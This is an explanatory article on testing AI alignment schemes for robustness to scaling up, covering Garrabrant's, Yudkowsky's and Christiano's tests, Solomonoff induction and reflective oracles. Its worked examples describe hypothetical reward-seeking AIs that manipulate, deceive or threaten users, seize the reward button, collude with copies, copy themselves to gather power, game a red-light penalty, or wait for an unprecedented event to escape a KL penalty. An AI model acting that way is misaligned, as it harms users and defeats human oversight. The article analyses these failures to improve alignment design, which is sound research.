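# Robustness to scaling up: testing alignment schemes against idealised predictors

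## What does it mean for an alignment scheme to be robust to scaling up?

A proposal for aligning artificial intelligence is robust to scaling up if the resulting AI stays safe, or at least fails gracefully, however capable its parts become. Researchers mostly test this by thought experiment. They imagine replacing the system's trained parts with far better ones, sometimes perfect ones, and work out what the whole system would then do. If it would do something terrible, the proposal was safe only because its parts were weak.

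An alignment scheme is a proposed way of building or training an AI so that it does what its designers intend. It might be a training procedure, an arrangement of several models that check one another, or a rule about when the system must stop and ask. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a scheme for creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". In outline, people watch an agent and give feedback on what it does. This feedback is used to train a reward model to score behaviour as those people would. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error in pursuit of reward, and the reward model provides the reward.

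The reward model and the agent's behaviour are learned components, meaning parts of a scheme that are produced by training rather than written by hand. Most learned components predict, plan or judge. A predictor gives probabilities for what will happen next or what a person would say. A planner searches for actions that will score well, and a judge, such as a reward model, supplies the score. Designers directly control how these components are connected, but they have much less control over the components themselves. They choose the data and the training objective, but they don't directly choose how skilled the resulting components are, and next year's components will probably be more skilled.

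Most of the trouble comes from the training objective. It has to be something a computer can calculate, such as a game score or a person's rating, and what designers want is rarely like that. So they train on a proxy objective, which agrees with the intended goal in the cases they thought of. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a learner that plays video games and is rewarded according to its score. The programmers want it to play the game, and while the learner is weak, playing is the only way it can score. A stronger learner might find a glitch that yields enormous scores, and would then exploit the glitch and ignore the game. The proxy was flawed from the start, but the weak learner couldn't exploit the flaw, so making a system more capable can make it worse at the intended task.

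### Garrabrant's definition and his check

Scott Garrabrant's post *Robustness to Scale* (2018) gave the property its usual name and defined it as the AI system's safety case would require: the system "does not depend on not being too powerful". Garrabrant was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Under his definition, a system may be weak, but its designers may not use that weakness as a reason for calling it safe.

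Garrabrant suggests checking for this property by imagining that the AI maximised whatever it is optimising for. For the game player, that means the highest score that any sequence of button presses can produce. For an agent trained against a reward model, it means the behaviour that the reward model scores highest of all possible behaviours, including strange ones that no human rater ever saw. The designer then decides whether that outcome is acceptable. The designer doesn't need to know how a machine would reach it, so the check works even on a scheme that nobody has implemented.

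Garrabrant uses no symbols, but a few make the logic clearer. Let *U* be an option's proxy score and *V* be how good the option is by the designers' standards. A system of limited ability picks the option with the highest *U* from the set *S* of options it can find. Greater capability means a larger *S*. As *S* grows, the *U* of the chosen option can only rise or stay the same, but its *V* need not rise and may drop sharply when a new option enters the set. The check amounts to letting *S* contain every option and examining the *V* of the one chosen.

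Garrabrant describes two ways a scheme can fail. In one, the designers expect the AI to do its task in a certain way, but it becomes smart enough to find a disastrous way they never considered. An example from Taylor and colleagues fits this description. A research team asks a system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but not with a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that run fast, efficient experiments and do great damage to the biosphere.

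In the other failure, designers restrict an AI so that the best remaining way for it to do what it has an incentive to do also has a side effect they like. The scaled-up AI finds a way around the restrictions and no longer produces the side effect. Garrabrant gives no example, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at UC Berkeley, had already described one in an essay preserved on Arbital as *Scalable AI control*. A user rewards a reinforcement learner by pressing a button when it has done something useful. The learner has an incentive to get reward, the restriction is that it gets reward only when the user presses the button, and the useful work is the side effect. A sufficiently able learner may manipulate, deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button.

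These two failures need different repairs. When the AI takes an unforeseen route, the designers have stated the task badly, and in principle they could state it better. When it gets around a restriction, the designers never asked for what they wanted. They relied on restrictions to get it anyway, and adding another restriction doesn't change that.

The same post names two related properties. A scheme is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on its components being powerful enough, and robust to relative scale if it does not depend on them being about equally powerful. In a comment under the post, the LessWrong user habryka called the question of how robust a design is to scaling up one of his "go-to hammers" for evaluating alignment proposals.

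### The omnipotence test

Garrabrant presented his post as drawing attention to a concept that was at least eleven years old by then. In a draft chapter dated 31 August 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that later became MIRI, called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" that exposes broken designs. He argued that if an AI would hurt people given magic, its architecture is wrong whether or not it ever gets any. The chapter appeared in print as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

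Yudkowsky later turned the remark into a named test on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where he wrote much of the material on alignment. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he supposes that an AI suddenly becomes omniscient and omnipotent, so that it knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the AI's code would then lead to bad outcomes, he thinks the designers should treat this as a bug, however remote such powers are. An AI that passes the test is "omni-safe".

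An AI can pass by failing safely, without making good use of unlimited power or using it at all. For example, it passes if it notices that something very odd has happened and suspends itself to disk.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI whose programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and stand ready to press a pause button. That scheme assumes that no gain will come faster than a programmer can react, and the test stipulates that one will. In his omni-safe alternative, the AI itself would detect any capability that nobody has vetted and pause until somebody approves it. Yudkowsky thinks such detection ought to be possible but does not show how to do it, and making a detector that works at every level of capability is a demanding requirement.

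The test is also stricter than a test of outcomes. It is a special case of Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, a broader design rule that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. An AI that searches for an exit from a perfectly sealed room does no damage, but it still breaks the rule because only the walls make it harmless. Yudkowsky still wants walls, but as a second line of defence around an AI that would not try to escape.

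Yudkowsky's term "omni-safety" was in use by early December 2015 at the latest. The surviving copies of the Arbital pages show only when they were last edited, which for the omnipotence test is 1 April 2016. But *Advanced safety*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, was last edited on 16 December 2015 and already defines "omni-safe" as the extreme case of "advanced-safe". A proposal is advanced-safe if it succeeds, or fails safely, when the AI becomes much smarter than its developers. Christiano's essay, which the bibliography in Taylor and colleagues dates to 5 December 2015, mentions "omni-safety" as a term he hoped "scalable" control would replace.

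### Christiano's scalability

Christiano used "AI control" to mean getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. Most researchers now call this alignment. He wanted scalable approaches, meaning ones that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. A companion essay, Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research*, contrasts these with approaches that become "increasingly unstable or unwieldy as AI improves". Christiano would still call a technique scalable if it made future systems 1% harder to deploy, but not if it relied on future researchers having new insights.

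Christiano then raised a difficulty that the omnipotence test does not address. AI does not advance along a single scale of "capability", so it means little to call a technique scalable without saying what kind of progress it can handle. He settled for simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimisation methods and richer classes of model, and left wider possibilities until some technique could handle these.

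Christiano saw an especially neat way to extrapolate supervised and reinforcement learning. These methods produce systems that optimise an explicit feedback signal, so one can imagine systems that optimise it better and better until, in the limit, they choose whichever output gets the highest reward. Garrabrant described the same check more than two years later. Christiano credited the general approach to MIRI.

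He acknowledged that the extrapolation assumes reinforcement learning stays dominant, which he thought plausible but unlikely, and that nobody gets better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. He held these things fixed to see the problem of reward design clearly. His actual forecast was much more optimistic, and he believed that doing nothing at all about alignment would probably turn out fine.

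By the following summer, the idea had become a premise of MIRI's research agenda on machine learning. Taylor, Yudkowsky and their colleagues, who cited Christiano's essay, called a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends critically on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to think of some strategy.

### What each author takes to the limit

Garrabrant, Yudkowsky and Christiano would agree about many schemes, and the reward button fails all three of their tests. But each test scales up something different. Garrabrant increases the degree of optimisation and keeps the objective fixed. Yudkowsky increases knowledge and power to their maximum all at once, without explaining how the system acquired them. Christiano increases whatever machine learning looks likely to improve, and goes to a limit only where the mathematics offers an obvious one.

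For example, the monitored AI with its pause button fails the omnipotence test, but by Christiano's standard the verdict would depend on whether foreseeable improvements could outpace the programmers, which is partly a question of fact.

Garrabrant's and Christiano's checks disagree in a different way about imitation. Suppose a company trains a car to predict what an expert human driver would do next, and then do the same. If the predictions were as accurate as possible, the car would be a perfect copy of an expert driver, no more alarming than the original, so it does well on Garrabrant's check. But Christiano used this example to illustrate a technique that does not scale. Humans take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, so the copy will add the same unnecessary delay however good the learning algorithm gets. Cars that optimise directly for a safe, smooth and quick journey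 will outperform it.

Christiano's scalability thus requires both that the system stays aligned and that the scheme stays competitive, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unaligned system it would replace. He later listed these requirements separately in *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides with the same title as the essay. The slides compare a "benchmark AI" with its "aligned analog". The analog should be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and should remain so "as the ingredients improve". Garrabrant's term covers only safety, so a scheme can be robust to scaling up and still be too slow or too cautious to be worth using.

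### The perfect predictor as a special case

Many schemes contain a predictor, and the maximisation check has a definite answer for predictors. Training usually rewards a predictor with a score such as the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If outcome *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ* and the predictor announces *qᵢ*, its average score is the sum of *pᵢ* log *qᵢ* over all outcomes, which is greatest when every *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*. A predictor that maximised its objective would therefore announce the true probabilities, given the information it has. Replacing a learned predictor with a perfect one applies Garrabrant's check to that component alone and leaves the rest of the scheme unchanged.

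In Yudkowsky's terms, the substitution makes one part of the scheme, the predictor, nearly omniscient but not omnipotent. Its only power comes from the rest of the scheme acting on its output. In a comment on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a reader considers the case where one subsystem becomes omniscient and the others do not, and calls safety in that case desirable but "pretty ambitious".

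Christiano's party-planning example shows what this substitution can reveal. In it, an assistant uses a predictor to estimate how the user would rate each possible party plan, and a planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. With a mediocre predictor, the assistant makes ordinary mistakes. With a perfect one, it reliably picks the plan the user would rate highest, which may sound good but lead to a bad party. Since every prediction was correct, the fault must lie in how the scheme uses the predictions. Garrabrant's post describes a more hopeful variant, a system that predicts humans and takes only actions the predicted humans would approve of. Even with perfect predictions, its safety depends on how well those humans can distinguish good plans from plans that only sound good.

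The substitution is narrower than the tests it comes from, because a scheme can survive a perfect predictor and still fail once its planner improves. "Perfect" also needs to be specified, since a top score on the training data doesn't determine what the predictor will output on inputs unlike any in the data. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) discusses a common way to specify it, which is to suppose unlimited data and computing power. The usual mathematical stand-in is Solomonoff induction, which predicts using every program that fits the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Adam Shimi, commenting under Garrabrant's post, summarised robustness to scaling up as the question "does it break in the limit of optimality?", which suits this use of the idea well.

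### Knowing that a scheme is not robust

Yudkowsky wants designers to treat a failed omnipotence test as a bug to fix. Garrabrant asks less of them, saying that he wrote his post to communicate rather than persuade. He allows that people might reasonably decide to build an artificial general intelligence that is not robust to scale, but they "should at least realize" that they are doing so. Still, schemes that do not feel strongly robust make him very worried, partly because he expects large capability gains to come quickly. He also thinks robustness is very difficult to achieve, so people may have to rely on systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far.

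That concession is harder to act on than it sounds. Using a scheme that is safe only up to some level of capability requires knowing roughly where that level is and being able to tell when a learned component is getting near it. In the video-game example, the programmers would have to stop training before the learner finds the glitch, even though they don't know the glitch exists.

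## What is an idealised predictor?

An idealised predictor is an imagined predictor with no practical limits on data or computation, which a researcher substitutes for a learned one. A full specification includes the hypotheses it considers, the weight each gets before any data arrive, and how those weights change as data come in.

The usual idealised predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its hypotheses about the source of the data are computer programs.

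### Solomonoff induction step by step

The construction starts with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. Programs and data are both strings of bits, so a camera feed becomes one long string of zeros and ones. The predictor's task is to give probabilities for the next bit.

A program of *k* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, the probability of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives this apparent preference for simplicity from treating programs equally. Every string of some great length *L* gets the same weight, 2⁻ᴸ. A program that needs only *k* bits ignores whatever follows them, so 2ᴸ⁻ᵏ of these strings do the same thing as that program, and their combined weight is 2⁻ᵏ.

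The probability of seeing a string *x* is then the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

The sum leaves out padded copies, so it counts each program once. The last step is to condition on the data *x*, which gives a probability of *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*) that the next bit is 1, where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1. Programs whose output doesn't match *x* appear in neither sum, and the others keep their relative weights.

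Every program in this version outputs definite bits. Another version uses programs that output probabilities, and multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. The two versions agree up to a constant factor, and the second is easier to follow in an example.

Suppose there are only two programs. One is 10 bits long and gives every bit a probability of 1/2. The other is 20 bits long and predicts every bit correctly. Their starting weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. Each observed bit halves the shorter program's weight and leaves the longer program's weight unchanged. After 10 bits the odds are even, and after 20 they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the longer program. The combined probability for the correct next bit starts just above 0.5, reaches 0.75 after 10 bits and is about 0.9995 after 20.

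In the version with definite bits, 10 extra bits of program also take 10 bits of evidence to overcome. The coin-flipping hypothesis becomes a 10-bit instruction followed by a literal copy of the data, so its length after *n* bits is 10 + *n*. After 10 bits it is as long as the 20-bit rule, and from then on the rule is the shorter description.

### The error bound

Solomonoff induction owes much of its standing to a theorem that bounds its total error. Let *μ* be the true environment, the process that generates the data, and suppose that some program can compute its probabilities. Let *K*(*μ*) be the length of the shortest such program. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over each possible next bit. Over an endless sequence, the expected total error is at most *K*(*μ*) ln 2 plus a constant. Solomonoff published this result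 14 years after the theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

The proof needs only the fact that the predictor gives every string at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that *μ* gives it, which holds because the program for *μ* is one of the terms in the sum. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, takes logarithms of this inequality to show that the predictor's total logarithmic score is never more than *K* bits worse than the true program's, however long the sequence is. This bound also limits the squared error, which gives the theorem.

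In the two-program example, the probabilities the predictor assigns to the correct bits fall short of 1 by a total of about 5.25 over an infinite sequence. The corresponding bound, which uses the longer program's share of the starting weight (1 in 1,025), is about 6.93.

The theorem limits the total error but not when errors occur. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693, ignoring the constant. If the probability of a 1 is off by 0.1, so is the probability of a 0, and the prediction adds 0.02 to the total. The bound therefore allows about 34,000 predictions that are off by more than 0.1, and any particular prediction could be among them, including one that a dangerous decision depends on. Predictions can be odd even for the simplest sequence. After *n* ones in a row, the predictor gives a zero a probability of roughly 2 to the minus *K*(*n*),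 where *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest description of the number *n*. This probability jumps whenever *n* is easy to describe, so it is higher after exactly 2²⁰ ones than after a typical seven-digit number of them. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that this may seem absurd, but they see some sense in being cautious about simple numbers.

The expected total is also an average over data that the true environment generates, so it gives little assurance about histories that the environment rarely or never produces. Many alignment schemes ask their predictors hypothetical questions, which can involve such histories.

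The whole environment must also be computable; otherwise, the predictor may not learn a rule that covers only part of it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a sequence, constructed by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. This rule is simple, but the odd-numbered bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts in a way that no program can generate the sequence. At infinitely many even positions, the standard predictor gives the correct bit a probability well below 1.

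An idealised predictor also depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the machine shifts the error bound only by a constant, and that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg points out that the ratio between the probabilities that two predictors with different machines assign to a given sequence "can be literally anything". So if a thought experiment relies on what the predictor would conclude from a modest amount of data, it has to assume a reasonably natural machine, and nobody has a precise definition of "natural".

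A trained predictor that comes very close to the ideal may not satisfy the bound either. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor whose average logarithmic score is only *η* bits worse than the ideal predictor's, when environments are drawn with the weights that Solomonoff induction gives them. Its extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is only of order *η*, but in a single rare environment it can be of order *η*·2ᴷ. To show this, they pick an opening string to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability, and replace the forecasts that follow it with coin flips. This barely worsens the average score because the string is so rare, but in an environment that always begins with it, the predictor makes every one of those bad forecasts. If *η* is a thousandth of a bit and the environment is 30 bits, the total error could be on the order of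 a million, compared with a bound of about 21 for the ideal predictor.

### Why no computer can run it, and why it can't predict itself

Calculating *M*(*x*) requires finding every program that outputs *x*. A computer could run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total when it outputs *x*. The total would approach *M*(*x*) from below, but nobody could tell how close it was, because a program that has output nothing for a billion steps may still output *x* later.

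A short argument, which Sterkenburg adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows that no cleverer method would help. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence. A second program could run the first at each step and output a bit to which the first assigned a probability of at most 1/2. The second program's output is a computable sequence, but the first program never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns to predict that sequence. Every predictor that a computer can run therefore fails on some computable sequence.

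Solomonoff's forecasts are limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value. The estimates may get worse before they get better, and nobody can tell when they have settled.

The predictor's hypotheses are computable worlds. A world that contains the predictor, and in which somebody acts on its forecasts, is generally not computable, so it isn't among the hypotheses and the error bound doesn't cover it. Theorists usually widen the class of hypotheses slightly to include *M* itself, but the forecasts are ratios of *M*'s values, and those ratios still fall outside it. Plain Solomonoff induction therefore can't properly represent a user who reads the forecast before deciding what to do, or two AI systems that each have an ideal predictor and are trying to anticipate each other.

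Making the predictor more powerful doesn't solve this. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that tells whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A machine with one could predict every ordinary program, but it couldn't in general predict another machine with the same device. Kusum notes that the same problem arises with any oracle whose answers are deterministic.

### Reflective oracles

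*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) closes the gap by letting some of the answers be random. A reflective oracle is an imagined device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that may themselves consult it. Each question asks whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, for some *p* between 0 and 1. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above *p* and always answers no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent with the programs' outputs.

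Their running example is Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player A wins if the choices match, and player B wins if they differ. If both players are programs with access to each other's code, and each predicts the other by running its code, then A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever. Even without this loop, no correct forecast would be possible while both players are deterministic. If A plays heads, B will play tails, so A should have played tails.

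Both programs can now query the same reflective oracle. A queries whether B's probability of heads is above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. B makes the same query about A and does the opposite. Suppose B's probability of heads were above 1/2. The oracle would have to answer yes to A, so A would certainly play heads. It would then have to answer yes to B, so B would certainly play tails, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so B's probability must be exactly 1/2, and so must A's. Because both probabilities equal the threshold, the oracle can randomise its answers. If it answers each query with a fair coin flip, each player plays heads half the time, and every answer is correct.

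Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle does this consistently for all machines at once. They also showed that agents who use it to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random.

The same method answers Putnam's argument. A world could use the oracle to find out which bit a predictor assigns the higher probability, and then output the other one. With a suitable oracle, that world can be one of the predictor's own hypotheses. The predictor eventually settles on a probability of exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers at random with equal odds, so the world's next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 1/2 is the right forecast.

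A researcher can therefore include in a thought experiment people who respond to the predictor's forecasts, other AIs with equally good predictors, and the predictor itself as a physical part of the world. Plain Solomonoff induction leaves these out, but here none of them needs special treatment. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted other players to be an ordinary part of an agent's environment, like rocks or clouds.

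### What later work changed

The original existence proof gave no way to calculate an oracle's answers, which might have been far harder to compute than Solomonoff's forecasts. A 2016 conference paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a limit-computable reflective oracle for machines that output single bits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the construction to larger sets of symbols. By the standard of limit computability, then, a predictor that can model itself need not be harder to compute than one that can't.

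Wyeth and colleagues use their oracle to solve an old problem in game theory. Each player should assign some probability to the strategies the others actually use, but those strategies depend on what the others believe about that player. The solution is a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face.

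Kusum's paper returns to pure prediction and shows that a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle learns partial rules such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it", whatever generates the other bits. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, so this hypothesis does too. The usual error bound therefore applies, with the length of the rule in place of the length of a program for the whole world. This helps in thought experiments, because a researcher can assume that the predictor has learned how a user rates plans without also assuming that a short program describes everything else the user does.

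*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a different oracle, which answers questions only about the forecasts of one particular predictor. That predictor considers every world whose machines may consult the oracle, including worlds that contain the predictor itself. The paper proves that such an oracle exists, but not that it is unique. When a machine might run forever without output, a reflective oracle has to assign the missing probability to 0 or 1, and the definition doesn't specify how. The newer oracle avoids this arbitrary choice. But agents built on it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and agents with different starting weights can no longer share one oracle.

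Neither device determines how an agent should act on its predictions. Suppose two identical AIs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* choose actions by the consequences they cause, so they defect. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their own choice as evidence about what a copy will choose, so cooperating is rational for them. A thought experiment with several AIs therefore has to specify their decision rule as well as their predictors.

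All the machines consult the same oracle, and in a game with several equilibria, different oracles produce different equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If they share an oracle that corresponds to keeping left, both will keep left without having agreed to. Real AI systems would need some other way to coordinate, so if a scheme looks safe or dangerous because its AIs coordinate smoothly, that result may come from the oracle.

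### Cheaper stand-ins

Many questions about alignment schemes can be answered without Solomonoff induction or an oracle. johnswentworth mentions exact Bayesian updating on a low-level model of physics. This predictor knows the laws of physics and is uncertain only about how the particles are arranged. It gives each possible starting arrangement a probability, works out what its sensors would record in each case, and discards the arrangements that don't match the actual recordings. The calculation is enormous, but the hypotheses are a much narrower set than all programs. They all describe the same kind of universe, which rules out the strange simulated worlds behind the malign prior argument, according to which agents living inside a Solomonoff predictor's programs could steer its output.

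Low-level physics suits questions about whether a scheme can identify what its designers care about. Suppose a scheme is meant to read off from the predictor's model whether a patient has recovered. A model of physics contains positions and velocities, but no variable for "recovered". Even with perfect predictions, the scheme would still need some way to infer the patient's recovery from the particles. Physics is a poor choice for questions about mutual prediction, because a computer that tracks every particle in the world would have to track the particles it is made of.

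A large Bayes net is simpler still. It is a network of variables connected by arrows, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In a model of a hospital ward, an arrow might run from "infection" to "fever" and another from "fever" to "nurse gives paracetamol". Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any complete state of the ward. Inference means calculating the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the observed ones. With 300 yes-or-no variables, brute-force inference would mean going through 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation is still finite, so it is computable in principle.

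A researcher can draw a Bayes net predictor's whole model on paper and point to the variable that a scheme reads, which is why the builder–breaker method has used one as a test case. The net is well suited to studying how a scheme extracts information the predictor already has, but poorly suited to studying what happens when a predictor comes up with a hypothesis that nobody foresaw, because whoever draws the net chooses its variables in advance. Studying unforeseen hypotheses requires a predictor with an open-ended supply of them, and Solomonoff induction has the widest supply of the three.

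There may also be a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could run. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes how to predict sequences efficiently, assuming it is feasible to estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Such a predictor would be useful for testing whether a scheme's failure depends on unlimited computation.

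The choice of idealised predictor matters most when a scheme fails with one and passes with another. In a comment under johnswentworth's post, John_Maxwell raised the malign prior as a possible example, and asked whether such failures would arise from scaling any algorithm or only from one particular idealisation. johnswentworth replied that designers with unlimited computation may use Solomonoff induction in their solution, but don't have to. If they can avoid a problem "by e.g. simply not using Solomonoff induction", he considers it easy. He considers a problem hard if nobody knows how to solve it with any predictor, however powerful.

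## How is a scheme tested against a perfect predictor?

The tester takes a description of an alignment scheme and works out what the scheme would do if its learned components were perfect. The test has four steps.

1. List the learned components, and write down what training rewards each one for.
2. Replace each component with its ideal version. A predictor now gives the true probabilities, given what it can observe, and a planner finds the plan with the highest score.
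3. Work out which output the whole scheme selects, and decide whether that output is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, put the weaknesses back one at a time until the output becomes acceptable again. The weakness that makes the difference is the limitation that had been keeping the scheme safe.

The test leaves the people in the scheme unchanged. A user who rates plans is still busy and fallible, and a clever enough plan can still fool them. The test also keeps walls and hand-written rules, but the tester should write down what each is supposed to guarantee.

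### The reward button

Suppose the learner in Christiano's reward button example has a learned predictor, which estimates how much reward each plan will bring, and a learned planner, which looks for the plan with the highest estimate. If both are perfect, the learner chooses the plan that actually brings the most reward. The scheme then fails, because a plan that seizes the button, or the wire behind it, brings reward all the time, while honest work brings reward only when the user is satisfied.

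The learner becomes useful again if it regains any one of several weaknesses: the planner never thinks of seizing the button, the predictor doesn't realise that this would work, or the learner can't carry it out. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes imagines an owner who gives such an AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion, after a year spent checking for law-breaking and "funny business". An AI that cares only about the button has good reason to earn the money honestly, as long as it can't brainwash the owner, steal the button or send out copies of itself to gather power. Byrnes admits that these limits are rather implausible for an AI that can make a billion dollars on its own, unless the owner has taken precautions.

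He also considers using two copies of the AI, one to propose a plan and the other to criticise it, with a button press for whichever is more convincing. The scheme still fails, because both copies would gain more by controlling the buttons than by winning arguments, and they could cooperate to do it.

The protection weakens as a better planner considers more plans. If one plan in a million earns its score by corrupting the signal, and the planner considers *n* random plans, the chance that at least one corrupts the signal is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

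| Plans considered | Chance of finding a corrupting plan |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A team could run the thousand-plan version a hundred times, with new plans each time, and still have a 90% chance of never finding a corrupting plan. Blocking the corrupting plans they know about would give limited protection. If they blocked 99% of the corrupting plans, one plan in a hundred million would still be dangerous. A search over ten million plans would then have about a 10% chance of finding one, but a search over a billion would again have a 99.995% chance.

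Real planners concentrate on plans that seem to score well instead of drawing plans at random. They may therefore reach corrupting plans much sooner, provided that the predictor accurately predicts how well such plans score.

Here, a more accurate predictor makes things worse. Suppose honest work brings 60 button presses, while seizing the button brings 100 if it works and none if it fails. Suppose also that it would in fact work. A mediocre predictor, with little information about the wiring or the user, gives the seizure a 5% chance of success and an expected score of 5, so the planner sticks to honest work. As the predictor improves, that estimate rises, and above 60% the seizure ranks first. A perfect predictor scores it at 100. Accuracy also lowers the scores of tampering plans that would fail, but a single plan that would work is enough for the planner to choose tampering.

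### Imitating a human driver

Christiano's imitation car has one learned component, which predicts what the expert driver would do. The car has no planner searching for a high score, so there is no signal to corrupt. However, even a perfect predictor copies the expert's slow reactions.

*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a simulator study in which drivers took 0.7 seconds on average to recognise an obstacle and begin to steer. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, a car travels 21 metres in that time. The collision-avoidance system in *REACT* (2025) responds in about 35 to 50 milliseconds, during which the car travels at most 1.5 metres. The comparison slightly favours the system, because its figure covers only the time to issue a warning.

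The scheme therefore stays safe but falls behind other systems, which gives manufacturers a reason to abandon it. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a system that learned from a teacher trained by trial and error in simulation, with no human trajectories to copy. The system scored 95.3 on a benchmark where the human driver scores 94.8. The margin is small, but a system trained only to imitate the human driver would not be trained to exceed that driver's score.

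The problem with the button returns when the car optimises a score instead of imitating human drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found that some of their simulated cars avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, keeping the reward but adding 30 minutes of human driving as a second training signal. This was enough to make the cars compatible with human drivers, whereas cars that learn only from playing against each other can develop "alien" conventions.

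The conclusion that the imitator is safe also depends on what "perfect" means. A predictor with the true probabilities copies the expert in every situation. An ideal predictor with finite data, such as Solomonoff induction, has to extrapolate to situations the expert never faced, and it gives some probability to actions the expert would never take.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, deal with this by having the imitator ask for help. It keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and assign the remaining probability to swerving. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1 and hands the decision to the human with probability 0.2. They prove that if an event would be unlikely with the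 human acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. Requests for help also become rare. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with fussy clients, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

The guesses become more dangerous when designers build a reward-seeking agent on top of the imitator, as is common with chatbots. Developers first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from what the base model would have done. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) test this technique by replacing the base model with an ideal Bayesian predictor of trusted humans.

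They found that the agent can wait for a simple, unprecedented event and then pursue reward almost without restraint. For every program that predicts the humans well, there is another that makes the same predictions until that event and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and the evidence before the event fits both equally well. The ideal predictor therefore assigns some probability to the reward-maximising behaviour, and the total penalty for that behaviour is at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

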